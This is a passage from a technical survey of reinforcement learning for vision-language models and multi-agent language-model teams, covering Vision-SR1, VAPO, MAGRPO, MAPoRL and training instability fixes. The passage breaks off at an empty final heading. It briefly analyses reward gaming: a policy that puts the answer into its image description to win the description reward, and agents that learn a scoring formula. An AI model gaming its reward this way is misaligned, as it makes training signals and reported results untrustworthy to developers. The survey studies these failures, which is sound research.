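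Vision-SR1 raised the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on seven benchmarks to 52.2 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent when training on the same data rewarded only the answer. The evidence that it reduced shortcuts is weaker. Li and colleagues measured how often the model answered correctly but gave a description from which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not find the answer. At 7 billion parameters, the published averages are 9.8 per cent with the description reward and 10.1 per cent without it, but averaging the seven published benchmark figures gives 8.7 per cent in both cases. At 3 billion parameters, averaging the benchmark figures gives 8.4 per cent with the reward and 9.1 per cent without it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on six benchmarks, Vision-SR1 scored 42.1 per cent at 7 billion parameters, below plain GRPO.

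The policy can also exploit the description reward. It knows the question when it writes the description, so it can solve the problem there and include the answer in the text. The second pass would then succeed even if the description did not match the picture. Having the policy describe the image before it sees the question might prevent this. In *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), models wrote descriptions this way, and answering from them instead of the images lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 to 3.4 points across four models. Such descriptions evidently keep most of what those models can see, although the study used them to diagnose errors, not to test Vision-SR1.

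### Forgetting the image during long reasoning

Reinforcement learning often trains models to reason at length, which can also make their answers less accurate. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three vision-language reasoning models at different stages of their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks with demanding images, accuracy after the full reasoning was more than 2 points below its peak.

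The researchers attribute this to visual forgetting, in which the model relies more on its own earlier text and less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. GPT-5 classified 55 per cent of one model's errors as perception errors and 33 per cent as logic errors. Stopping the reasoning early could recover about a third of the perception errors. This is a generous estimate because an error counted as recovered if any one of the stopping points gave the right answer, and a model that switches between yes and no will often give the right answer at some point by chance.

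In the example that Tian and colleagues plotted, the share of the model's attention on the image fell almost to zero. Showing the image again at four points in the reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points, so the model had not already written down all the useful information from the image.

Their training method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), tests whether the policy can still read the image partway through its reasoning. GPT-5 writes true and false claims about each training image without seeing the question. The method then cuts the policy's reasoning at 20 random points, adds a claim at each, and asks whether it is true. Later points count for more:

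weight = e^(1.5 × position)

where position runs from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end, so a claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The weighted share of correct judgements, multiplied by 0.1, is added to the reward only when the final answer is correct. Without that condition, the policy could raise its perception score by hardly reasoning at all.

The 7-billion-parameter VAPO model averaged 51.1 per cent on six mathematical benchmarks and 63.1 per cent on four general ones. The best earlier model of that size in the comparison scored 49.1 and 59.9. Those models were trained differently, so the margins do not isolate VAPO's effect. Varying the number of claims gives better evidence. With no claims, the method is ordinary GRPO, and accuracy rose as the researchers added claims, levelling off at about 20. During training, the policy's accuracy in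 judging the claims fell sharply and then recovered. Tian and colleagues suspect that the rewards for correct answers and format dominated at first and made the policy rely less on the image.

VAPO rewards the policy for reading the image when asked, but this does not ensure that the policy uses what it reads in its reasoning. VAPO also depends on GPT-5 to write the claims. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) avoids the outside model. It uses the policy's internal activity to find the tokens most closely tied to the image and gives them more weight in training, especially late in the reasoning. *Remember-R1* (2026) supervises how the policy uses visual evidence along its original chain of reasoning, and does not change how the finished model generates answers.

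## What changes when several language-model agents are trained together?

When several agents train together, each agent's reward depends on what the others produce, not only on the task and its own answer as it would if it trained alone. Suppose one agent writes a helper function and another writes the main program that calls it. Even a correct main program fails its tests if the helper is broken, and the behavior of the agent writing the helper changes with every update.

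### A formal model of a team

Researchers often describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Each agent's prompt gives it a partial view of the task's state, and the agent writes a response based on that prompt and its own history. The responses together determine the team's reward and the next state, and this repeats until the task is finished or the turns run out. The goal of training is to find a joint policy, with one policy for each agent, that maximises the expected total reward.

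Running every agent on the same weights saves memory, but an update meant for one role also changes the others. Many methods train the agents centrally, using information that no single agent has, such as everyone's responses and the team's result. After training, each agent acts only on its own view.

Rewards can also be shared or individual, and splitting a team reward badly can put the agents in conflict. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two agents each choose A or B. The team reward is 10 if both choose A, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose the developer gives each agent 5 when both choose A, but when only one chooses A, gives that agent 1 and the other 6. Each agent then prefers B whenever its partner chooses A, so the team can settle on one A and one B, for a total of 7 instead of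 10. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

Giving both agents the full team reward removes the conflict in this game, but it does not guarantee the best outcome in every game. If the team reward is 10 when both agents choose A, 7 when both choose B and 0 when their choices differ, then both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because either agent would reduce the reward to 0 by switching alone.

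Dividing a task among agents does not always make it easier to learn. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) derived bounds on the number of training examples needed when agents take turns writing parts of one answer. If each part can earn its reward independently, that number depends largely on the hardest part. If later parts depend on earlier ones, the difficulties add up and the team loses much of its advantage over a single model.

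### Why each agent's environment shifts

For any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment stays the same, but in joint training it changes because the other agents are learning too. If the agent that writes a helper function learns to make it return a list instead of a number, a main program that used to pass its tests will fail, even though the agent that writes the main program has not changed.

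The best behaviour for an agent can also depend on how its partner behaves. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, analysed a two-turn game in which an agent can either contribute to a joint effort or work independently. Contributing earns less at first but can unlock a higher reward later. If the partner contributes with probability p, contributing is worthwhile when

(R_joint − R_alone) · p ≥ R_alone − R_contribute

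If working alone earns 0.6, contributing earns 0.4 and a successful joint effort earns 1, the agent should contribute only if p is at least 0.5. A small change in the partner can therefore reverse which choice the agent should learn.

The formula fits a game in which both agents must contribute on the first turn, although the published description requires only one contribution. If one were enough, the incentive would be reversed. With the same numbers, contributing would be worthwhile only if p were at most 0.5, because a reliable partner would make the agent's own effort unnecessary, which is the basis of free-riding.

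Park and colleagues also calculated the best strategies for games of 10 and 20 turns. Against a fixed partner that contributed 50 to 70 per cent of the time, the best single-agent strategy tended to avoid contributing. Two agents that adapted to each other contributed much more often. The calculations used a simplified game without language models, but they show why training one agent against a frozen partner may not produce cooperation.

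Updating the components in turn does not remove the problem. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a model and training its harness, the software that controls how the model runs and uses tools. The two became progressively less compatible, and performance fell. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train both a policy that generates the harness and a policy that carries out the task. This version averaged a 70.3 per cent success rate on three benchmarks, the highest of the methods compared.

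### MAGRPO: one advantage for the whole team

Multi-Agent GRPO (MAGRPO), from Liu, Chen and colleagues, extends GRPO to a team with a shared reward. Each agent has its own weights. A training step works as follows:

1. Each agent receives its own prompt for the same task and generates a group of responses.
2. The algorithm combines the agents' first responses into one joint solution, their second responses into another, and so on.
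3. A reward function scores each joint solution. In tasks with several turns, the agents receive feedback and respond again.
4. For each turn, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that turn onwards and subtracts the group's average. The result is the joint solution's advantage.
5. Every agent updates its own weights using that same advantage.

Suppose two agents jointly write four programs, which earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The successful program has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Training reinforces both agents equally for the successful program. If a failed program combined a sound main function with a broken helper, training also discourages the sound function. Unlike standard GRPO, MAGRPO does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it uses neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

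Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on writing and programming. In one writing task, two Qwen3 agents with 1.7 billion parameters each summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. The reward was a formula based on the lengths of the summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words such as "however". Training with MAGRPO raised the pair's score to 94.5 per cent, compared with 36.7 for a single untrained 4-billion-parameter model and about 22 to 23 for untrained teams. The trained pair also produced text three times as fast as the single model because its agents wrote in parallel.

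The high score mainly shows that the agents learned the formula, because the test used the same measures as the training reward. It is also little evidence of better teamwork, because the single model had no training on that formula. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared the MAGRPO team with trained single models on the same type of task. A single model scored 91.7 per cent when trained with GRPO and 94.5 when trained with PPO, while the MAGRPO team scored 93.5. Most of the original gain could therefore have come from training on the formula.

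The programming results are more informative because part of the reward came from unit tests. Two Qwen2.5-Coder agents, each with 3 billion parameters, worked without communicating. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. The reward covered structure and syntax first, then test results, with a bonus if the main function used the helper properly. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 Python problems. The researchers also built CoopHumanEval, a version made up of problems that can be divided sensibly. The table shows the percentage of tests passed and the cooperation score.

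| Method | HumanEval tests | CoopHumanEval tests | CoopHumanEval cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7-billion-parameter model | 64.8 | 63.4 | – |
| Same model after GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 | – |
| Untrained pair, no communication | 42.5 | 40.1 | 24.0 |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 56.4 | 55.2 | 35.2 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 | 86.3 |

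Joint training clearly helped the pair. The one-turn team did worse than a trained single model on ordinary problems and better on divisible ones. This fits Su and Wu's analysis only loosely, because a main function still depends on its helper. The multi-turn team did best on both sets, but it also received error reports that the single model did not. The cooperation score also calls for some caution, because some HumanEval problems are so simple that the main function can earn the bonus merely by wrapping the helper. The researchers built CoopHumanEval partly to avoid this.

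### MAPoRL: training agents to discuss

MAPoRL trains agents to improve one another's answers. Each agent first answers a question alone. On every later turn, it reads all the previous answers and writes a new one. A majority vote decides the final answer.

The reward is a verifier model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Park and colleagues trained the verifier on answers labelled right or wrong rather than on human preferences, so it is a learned substitute for a verifiable reward. They trained the agents on separate questions, which reduced the risk of overfitting to the verifier.

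An agent's reward includes its own score and the average score of all agents on each later turn. A discount factor γ gives distant turns less weight:

reward = (own score + γ · average on next turn + γ² · average on the turn after, and so on) / (1 + γ + γ² + …)

Suppose an agent's first answer scores 0.2, but the average rises to 0.6 on the second turn and 0.9 on the third. With γ at 0.5, the first answer's reward is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.225) / 1.75, or about 0.41. The wrong answer gets more than its own score because later scores were higher, whether or not it helped raise them. Each agent then updates its policy with PPO, using its own value function and a KL penalty.

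The researchers could also add bonuses for good revisions. One bonus rewarded an agent for adopting a correct majority answer and penalised it for abandoning one. In two-turn discussions, it halved the share of cases in which an agent abandoned a correct majority answer, from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent. The bonuses improved final accuracy only modestly.

The main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.4 billion parameters. Training used two agents and three turns, and testing used three agents. Park and colleagues trained the agents on one task and tested them on another to see whether they had learned to discuss or just to solve the training problems. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another. The table shows accuracy in per cent after each turn.

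| Task, and training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K, trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| ANLI, untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI, trained on GSM8K | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

The trained and untrained agents perform identically in the first turn because training covered only the later turns. After three turns, the trained agents lead by 8.0 points on GSM8K, but almost half of that gap is because discussion made the untrained agents worse. When the trained agents answered GSM8K questions alone, they scored about 60 to 61 per cent, the same as the original model. The gain therefore seems to come from making better use of other agents' answers.

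When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate 1,280 of its best discussions, chosen from 12,800, accuracy on the third turn fell by 11.4 points, though more examples might have helped. All of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may behave differently.

### What does a comparison say about a team?

MAGRPO's rewards came from formulas and tests, and MAPoRL's came from a verifier trained on correctness. Such rewards are typical of joint training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the rewards in a curated collection of 84 works into eight families, none of which is named for human preferences. Some of these rewards could still be based on human judgements, because most of the families describe who receives a reward or which behaviour earns it. But none of the joint-training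 experiments described here used human comparisons.

Human comparisons would be harder to use for a team than for a single model. Suppose one agent researches a report, a second drafts it and a third checks it, and a person prefers one of the team's reports to another. The preferred report may have had better sources, a clearer draft or a more careful check. One agent may have done worse while the others made up for it. The person sees only the finished reports and can seldom tell these cases apart, so a reward model trained on these preferences can learn which reports people like without learning which agent's work made them better.

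A more informative comparison would keep two agents' work fixed and replace only the third's. A preference between the resulting reports would then reflect the third agent's choice, at least with those partners. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes a different addition, in which preferences over the team's joint strategy come first and each agent's individual preferences break ties.

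### Which comparisons identify an equilibrium?

The theory also points towards changing one agent at a time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of comparisons. In their model, each comparison comes with one label per agent, which records the sequence of events that was better for that agent. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The aim is to make the Nash gap small, where

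Nash gap = sum over agents of (best reward from changing alone − current reward)

For a single agent, data that cover the best policy can be enough, because a cautious algorithm can avoid actions the data barely cover. Zhang and colleagues proved that data covering an equilibrium are not enough for several agents. Their counterexample uses two games in which one player wants a high number and the other a low one. The rows are the first player's options and the columns are the second player's.

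| First player's choice | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium is top-left in the first game and bottom-right in the second. Suppose the data contain only those two combinations. Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so each label is equally likely to favour either one, and no amount of data can distinguish the games. Any policy therefore has a Nash gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games. Comparing top-right with either combination would distinguish them, given enough labels. Top-right is worth 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, so the first player's label would favour it about 62 per cent of the time in the first and 38 per cent in the second.

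Zhang and colleagues also proved that data covering an equilibrium and every change that one agent could make alone is enough. At an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing alone, so checking for one requires estimates of what those changes would earn, but not of what would happen if several agents changed together. The algorithm in the proof estimates the Nash gap cautiously and picks the joint policy with the smallest estimate, but it is too slow for practical use.

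Three agents with ten options each have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 joint choices. From any one joint choice, each agent can switch to nine other options, so changing at most one agent's option gives 1 + 3 × 9 = 28 joint choices, including the original. The other 972 require two or three agents to change. With five agents, changing at most one agent's option gives 46 of the 100,000 joint choices.

This greatly reduces the number of choices to evaluate, but the 28 choices are enough to check only one candidate, and a developer has to know which one to check. Each comparison also needs repeating because the labels are noisy. A joint choice that passes the check may still not be the best one available. In the earlier game with two equilibria, changing one agent's choice at a time would show that it is stable for both agents to choose B, but not that they would earn more if both chose A.

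The counterexample also depends on the players having opposing goals. If agents share one reward and train centrally, an algorithm can treat the team as a single agent, and data covering the best joint policy may be enough. Data on a merely good policy would not show whether one agent could improve it. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the data cover these differences as well as how actions change the state.

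Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in simple computer games, with labels simulated from the true scores. In Overcooked, a two-player cooperative cooking game, data from expert pairs alone led to an average score of 3.4. Replacing a quarter of the data with random play raised it to 35.3. When another quarter came from pairs with one expert and one weaker player, the score reached 221.8. But in a game about covering landmarks, all the datasets gave similar results, and in a chasing game the share of expert play mattered more.

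The researchers also noticed a shortcut like those in image preference data. Expert teams often follow a fixed routine from the start, so a reward model can give the routine high scores without learning which actions help.

The theory applies most directly when developers collect comparisons once and then train on them. With a verifiable reward, the agents can try a new combination and have it scored, so missing data are less of a problem as long as the agents explore enough. A frozen reward model can also score any new combination, but its score may be wrong if its training data contained nothing similar. Results from teams trained on unit tests are therefore weak evidence of how well a team would learn from a fixed set of human comparisons.

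### Training language-model teams on preferences

Liu, Li and colleagues came closest to reward-model fine-tuning of a whole team. They compared pairs of joint solutions, trained a reward model on the results and then trained the agents with a method based on MAGRPO. The labels came from fixed formulas and automatic checks, not people, so they could compare learning from preferences with learning directly from the score that produced those preferences.

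The tasks included writing summaries, programming, calling software functions and planning trips. In the table, agents with separate views see only their own prompts and histories, while those with a shared view see everything. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training | Summary score | Programs passing | Correct function calls | Sensible trip plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward, separate views | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
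| Preferences, separate views | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Preferences, shared view | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| Preferences, single model | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 |

Training on preferences worked nearly as well as training on the direct reward on some tasks, but the team with separate views lost almost half its accuracy on function calls. A single model trained on preferences beat that team on three of the four tasks. The team was more efficient, making about 1.0 function calls per agent compared with 2.3 for the single model.

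Results depended heavily on which model supplied the solutions used for comparison. When agents with separate views trained on comparisons with solutions from a model that saw everything, the share of passing programs fell from 61.0 to 20.3 per cent, perhaps because those solutions relied on information the agents didn't have. Using solutions from a larger model with the same limited view also lowered the summary score, by about 19 points.

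Collecting 80 comparison pairs in four rounds as the agents changed, instead of all at the start, raised accuracy on function calls from 7.5 to 14.8 per cent. Giving the older rounds less weight raised it to 22.7 per cent. This fits the idea that comparisons become less useful as the agents' behaviour moves away from what was compared. The comparisons still judged whole solutions, and the experiment did not test pairs in which only one agent's work differed.

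### Preference-trained models as partners

A model can also learn from preferences on its own and then join a group. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) argue in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* that standard methods prepare a model poorly for this, because its partners may reinterpret or ignore its messages. DPO, for example, treats the model's message as the action that takes effect, but in a group the effect depends on how the partners interpret the message, so the best message in training may not be the best one in use.

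Nath and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to interrupt group discussions and prompt the other participants to reconsider their reasoning. GPT-4o generated the training discussions, proposed interventions and scored them from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-scoring interventions formed a preference pair. The researchers then enlarged the data to 68,618 pairs for one task and 56,689 for the other. Two people checked 50 pairs from each task and agreed closely with each other on the first task and moderately on the second.

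In the card task, groups decided which cards to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. In the weights task, they used a balance to work out the weights of coloured blocks. The partners were copies of GPT-4o-mini, which received no training. Each intervention method was tested in 50 ten-turn discussions per task, under two conditions. Partners either responded normally or were told to acknowledge the advice without acting on it.

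The table shows the percentage of correct card solutions and the number of facts the group agreed on about the weights, reduced to account for errors. FAAF, the researchers' own method, trains the model to take account of the specific disagreement in the group.

| Training | Cards, normal | Cards, resistant | Weights, normal | Weights, resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 35.5 | 28.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
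| PPO with a reward model | 40.9 | 38.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 42.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| FAAF | 48.5 | 52.6 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

FAAF did best in three of these four columns. The results give weaker support to the explanation that DPO failed because partners changed its advice. If that were the cause, DPO's results should have fallen when partners resisted, but both of its scores in the table rose slightly. Its score on a finer measure of card accuracy did fall, from 83.1 to 79.4 per cent. FAAF's scores also rose when partners were told not to follow it. Nath and colleagues suggest that resistant partners kept restating the claims under discussion and so gradually agreed on more of them.

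GPT-4o both labelled the training data and extracted the groups' solutions and shared beliefs for scoring, which could favour methods that suit its preferences. Every group in the comparison also had an intervening model, so the study ranks the training methods but does not show how much any of them helped. Only one agent in each group had been trained, and its partners stayed fixed, so the study cannot show how preference training would work if the partners were learning too.

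## Why does training become unstable, and what steadies it?

Training can fail even when the reward is right, because the arithmetic that turns rewards into updates can go wrong. Each update follows a gradient, a list of numbers that sets how far and in which direction every parameter moves. The gradient norm, which measures the overall magnitude of these numbers, normally stays within a fairly narrow range. A sudden jump in the norm, called a gradient spike, can push the parameters so far that the model starts writing gibberish. In the worst cases, a number overflows, the computer records "not a number" (NaN), and the run is lost.

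One well-documented cause of instability in both vision-language models and agent teams is that GRPO and related algorithms rescale rewards with a mean and a standard deviation that sometimes fit the outputs badly. This happened to a vision-language reward model when nearly every output in a batch earned the same reward. It happens in teams when an agent acts more often in some runs than in others. Most of the evidence comes from training with rewards that compare an output with a known label or answer.

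### Training a reward model by reinforcement learning

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) encountered unstable training in *R1-Reward*, where they used reinforcement learning to train a reward model for questions about images. The model reads a question and two answers, reasons in writing, and names the better answer. It receives a reward when its choice matches the label in the preference data. About half of the 200,000 comparisons came from the human-annotated MM-RLHF dataset, and the rest from four other collections, including VLFeedback and POVID.

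The researchers first trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to imitate judgements written by GPT-4o. They then applied reinforcement learning using only the harder comparisons, which GPT-4o had not judged correctly on its first attempt. They began with Reinforce++, which keeps PPO's clipping but normalises advantages across the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. Training collapsed at around step 150, when the loss became NaN and the model filled its maximum response length with garbled text.

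### Where clipping gives no protection

PPO's clipping is supposed to prevent large updates, but it works in only one direction. For each token, with A as the advantage and the ratio as the token's current probability divided by its probability before the update, the loss is

loss = −min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

If A is +1 and the token has become far more likely, the minimum is the clipped value, 1.2, so the loss stays at −1.2 however large the ratio gets. If A is −1, the minimum is the unclipped value, so the loss grows with the ratio without limit.

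This design lets training push back when a token with a negative advantage, which should become less likely, has become more likely. But the push can be too strong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, which takes its probability from 0.005 per cent to 90 per cent. The ratio of the new probability to the old is e^9.9, or about 19,930. With an advantage of −1, the loss is also about 19,930, compared with around 1 for an ordinary token.

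A token's probability can move this far in the wrong direction because all outputs share the same parameters, so reinforcing one output can make a bad token in another more likely. Many developers also reuse each batch for several updates, which lets the ratio grow, and drop the KL penalty that would limit how far the policy moves.

The researchers' remedy, Pre-CLIP, limits the ratio to between 0.001 and 1,000 before the loss is calculated. In the example above, this reduces the loss from 19,930 to 1,000. Because the limited ratio is constant, the token also stops contributing to the gradient. Pre-CLIP affects only the most extreme cases. In another of the paper's examples, it leaves unchanged a token with an advantage of −0.5, a ratio of 134 and a loss of 67.

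### When almost every output succeeds

The advantage can also become extreme. Suppose 63 of 64 outputs earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0. The mean is 0.984 and the standard deviation is 0.124, so the failure gets an advantage of −0.984 / 0.124 = −7.9, while each success gets only +0.13. In general, a single failure among n outputs gets an advantage of −√(n − 1), which is about −16 for the batch of 256 that Zhang and colleagues use as their example.

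Reward models are especially prone to this because the task has only two possible answers, and a model soon gets most comparisons right. Preference labels are also noisy, so late in training the one "failure" in a batch may be a comparison that the annotator mislabeled, and it would have the largest effect on the update. An advantage of −16 also multiplies any ratio that clipping has failed to limit, so the two faults make each other worse.

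With GRPO, no output in a group of n can have an advantage larger than √(n − 1) in magnitude, whatever the rewards are. For groups of eight, the limit is about 2.6. Extreme advantages are therefore mainly a risk with large groups, such as the 64 answers per prompt in the original GRPO work, or with normalisation across a whole batch.

Zhang and colleagues added a filter that sets any advantage above 3 or below −3 to zero. The filter and Pre-CLIP make up most of their algorithm, StableReinforce. The filter has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. With pass/fail rewards, a failure's advantage falls below −3 whenever fewer than 10 per cent of the outputs fail. The filter then discards every failure in the batch, so training can only reinforce what the model already gets right.

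### Rewarding consistent reasoning

The policy also developed a fault that had nothing to do with overflow. It sometimes argued that the second answer was better and then chose the first. If that choice matched the label, training reinforced the whole output, including the reasoning that contradicted it. The researchers therefore had a judge model, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL, check whether the reasoning supported the choice:

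reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 1 or 0. A correct, properly formatted output earns 2 if it is consistent and 1.5 if it is not, while a wrong output earns at most 0.5. Because the consistency bonus is multiplied by the correctness term, a wrong choice gains nothing from being well argued.

Normalisation partly undoes this scaling. If 255 outputs in a batch earn 2 and one earns 1.5, that one gets an advantage of −16, the same as a wrong answer would get among 255 right ones. Late in training, the judge model's score for one output could therefore produce as large an advantage as a human label, unless the filter removes it.

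### What the repairs achieved

The table compares versions trained on the same 200,000 comparisons. The figures are the percentage of pairs judged correctly on VL-RewardBench.

| Training | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional score-only reward model | 56.0 | 48.7 | 56.4 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o only | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| Reinforce++ | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
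| StableReinforce without Pre-CLIP | 77.4 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| StableReinforce without the filter | 77.5 | 62.4 | 69.0 |
| StableReinforce | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |

With either safeguard alone, training was less steady but still improved on imitation, so one seems to be enough to prevent a complete collapse. Using both safeguards added 3 to 4.5 points, mostly on hallucination. The finished model's reasoning was about 15 per cent shorter than the base model's. The paper gives one result per version, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

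Much of the lead over the conventional reward model came before reinforcement learning began. Imitation alone added more than eight points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to letting the model compare the two answers directly instead of scoring each separately.

### Groups that teach nothing

Nearly equal rewards can produce an extreme advantage, but under GRPO a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal. Such groups become common as the policy improves. With eight answers per prompt and pass/fail rewards, they make up under 1 per cent of groups when the policy is right half the time, 43 per cent when it is right 90 per cent of the time, and 66 per cent when it is right 95 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, only about 43 prompts in a batch of 128 would still affect the update. The same amount of computation then produces a noisier gradient, because it averages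 over fewer prompts.

*DAPO* replaces such groups, and R1-Reward makes them less common by selecting harder comparisons. Normalising across the whole batch avoids the zeros, because when all the answers to a prompt are correct, they still score above the batch average. But training then reinforces answers partly because their prompt was easy.

A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so it seldom produces an empty group, but it can produce a misleading one. Scores of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.700 normalise to advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as for one correct answer and three wrong ones. If the difference of 0.001 is only noise in the reward model, the update gives that noise as much weight as a real difference in quality.

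In a team, a developer can also choose which agents to update. In *JoyAgents-R1*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the Chinese retailer JD.com with a master agent and four subagents, which answered questions, solved mathematics problems and called software functions. Each agent had its own 3-billion-parameter model. The rewards combined accuracy, measured by automatically comparing answers with a reference, a bonus for correct format and a penalty for extra steps.

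The method first runs the team once on a task. It then returns to each step of that run, samples four alternative actions, and lets the team continue from each one to the end. A run of four steps therefore needs 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 trajectories, whereas trying every combination of actions would take 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. The final rewards at each step form a group, and the method updates only the agents whose actions produced the five groups with the most varied rewards. It chooses a group with identical rewards only if there are fewer than five others.

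The team of agents reached 44.0 per cent accuracy with this selection and 40.0 per cent when every agent was updated. This advantage is tentative because it amounts to 20 questions in a test of 500, and Han and colleagues reported their best results. High reward variance is also an imperfect sign that a decision is important. The team continues after each sampled action, so two rewards may differ because of chance in a later agent's actions. The experiment measured accuracy and the number of reasoning rounds, so it does not show whether the gradients became steadier.

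### One baseline for agents that act at different rates

Teams have a further problem, because some agents may act more often than others. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when GRPO computes the advantage for every agent's actions from the whole team's results. Each run of the team earns one reward R, and every action in that run receives the advantage (R − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across the group of runs. Each run counts once in μ and σ, but an agent that acts nine times in a run contributes nine actions to its own update, all with that run's advantage.

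For agent k, let μ_k and σ_k be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the agent's own actions. Let z stand for the part of an action's gradient that depends on the model and not on the reward. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The action's gradient is z · (R − μ) / σ, so its squared size is |z|² · (R − μ)² / σ².
2. If |z|² is unrelated to the reward, the average of this product is the average of |z|² times the average of (R − μ)² / σ².
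3. Writing R − μ as (R − μ_k) + (μ_k − μ) and squaring gives σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)² on average. The cross term disappears because R − μ_k averages zero over the agent's own actions.

The agent's average squared gradient is therefore its usual value multiplied by

factor = ( σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)² ) / σ²

Step 2 omits a correction for any relationship between |z|² and the reward. Feng and colleagues argue that this correction is usually small, because the reward reflects the final result while z depends mostly on local word choices.

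Suppose a team answers a question ten times. Nine runs succeed with one search each, and the tenth fails after nine searches. The team's mean reward is 0.9 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The search agent has acted 18 times, nine times in successful runs and nine times in the failed one, so its own mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25. The factor is

( 0.25 + (0.5 − 0.9)² ) / 0.09 = 0.41 / 0.09 ≈ 4.6

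This comes from the individual advantages, which are +0.33 for each search in a successful run and −3 for each search in the failed run. The failed run's advantage is large in magnitude because the team rarely fails, but that run contains half of the search agent's actions.

Dr. MAS replaces μ and σ with μ_k and σ_k, so it normalises each agent's advantages over that agent's own actions. The searches in the example now get +1 or −1, and the factor is 1 by construction.

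The shared baseline is not always harmful. If an agent acts the same number of times in every run, its rewards have the same mean and variance as the team's, so its factor is 1. With pass/fail rewards, the factor is also 1 when the team succeeds exactly half the time, however unevenly the agents act, because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean and every advantage is +1 or −1. The mismatch matters most on tasks that the team nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

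### Can this factor explain the spikes?

Feng and colleagues tested two kinds of team. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for invalid actions. In the mathematics team, a solver proposed an answer and a verifier accepted it or sent it back once. In the search team, a verifier decided whether there was enough information, a search agent looked for more, and an answer agent wrote the reply.

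Under ordinary GRPO, both teams had gradient spikes, and the search agent's were the largest. In one run with separate 7-billion-parameter models, that agent's gradient norm rose above 80 and then became NaN, and the team learned to answer without searching. With Dr. MAS, the gradients stayed much smoother.

The derivation probably explains only part of this. The paper's proof covers the case where the factor approaches infinity, but with one reward per run the factor can't exceed the number of runs in the group minus one. The search team used groups of five, so the factor was at most 4, which at most doubles the typical gradient. The mathematics team used groups of eight, and each agent acted once or twice per run, so the limit is about 1.7. Something else must have turned increases of this size into NaN.

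One possible cause is the fault that Zhang and colleagues found in clipping. The search experiments made five updates per batch, enough for token probabilities to drift, and clipping does not limit the loss on a failed action that has become more likely. A larger negative advantage would increase that loss further. Neither paper tested the combination, and the mathematics team had spikes without repeated updates, so this can't be the whole explanation either.

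### How much accuracy improved

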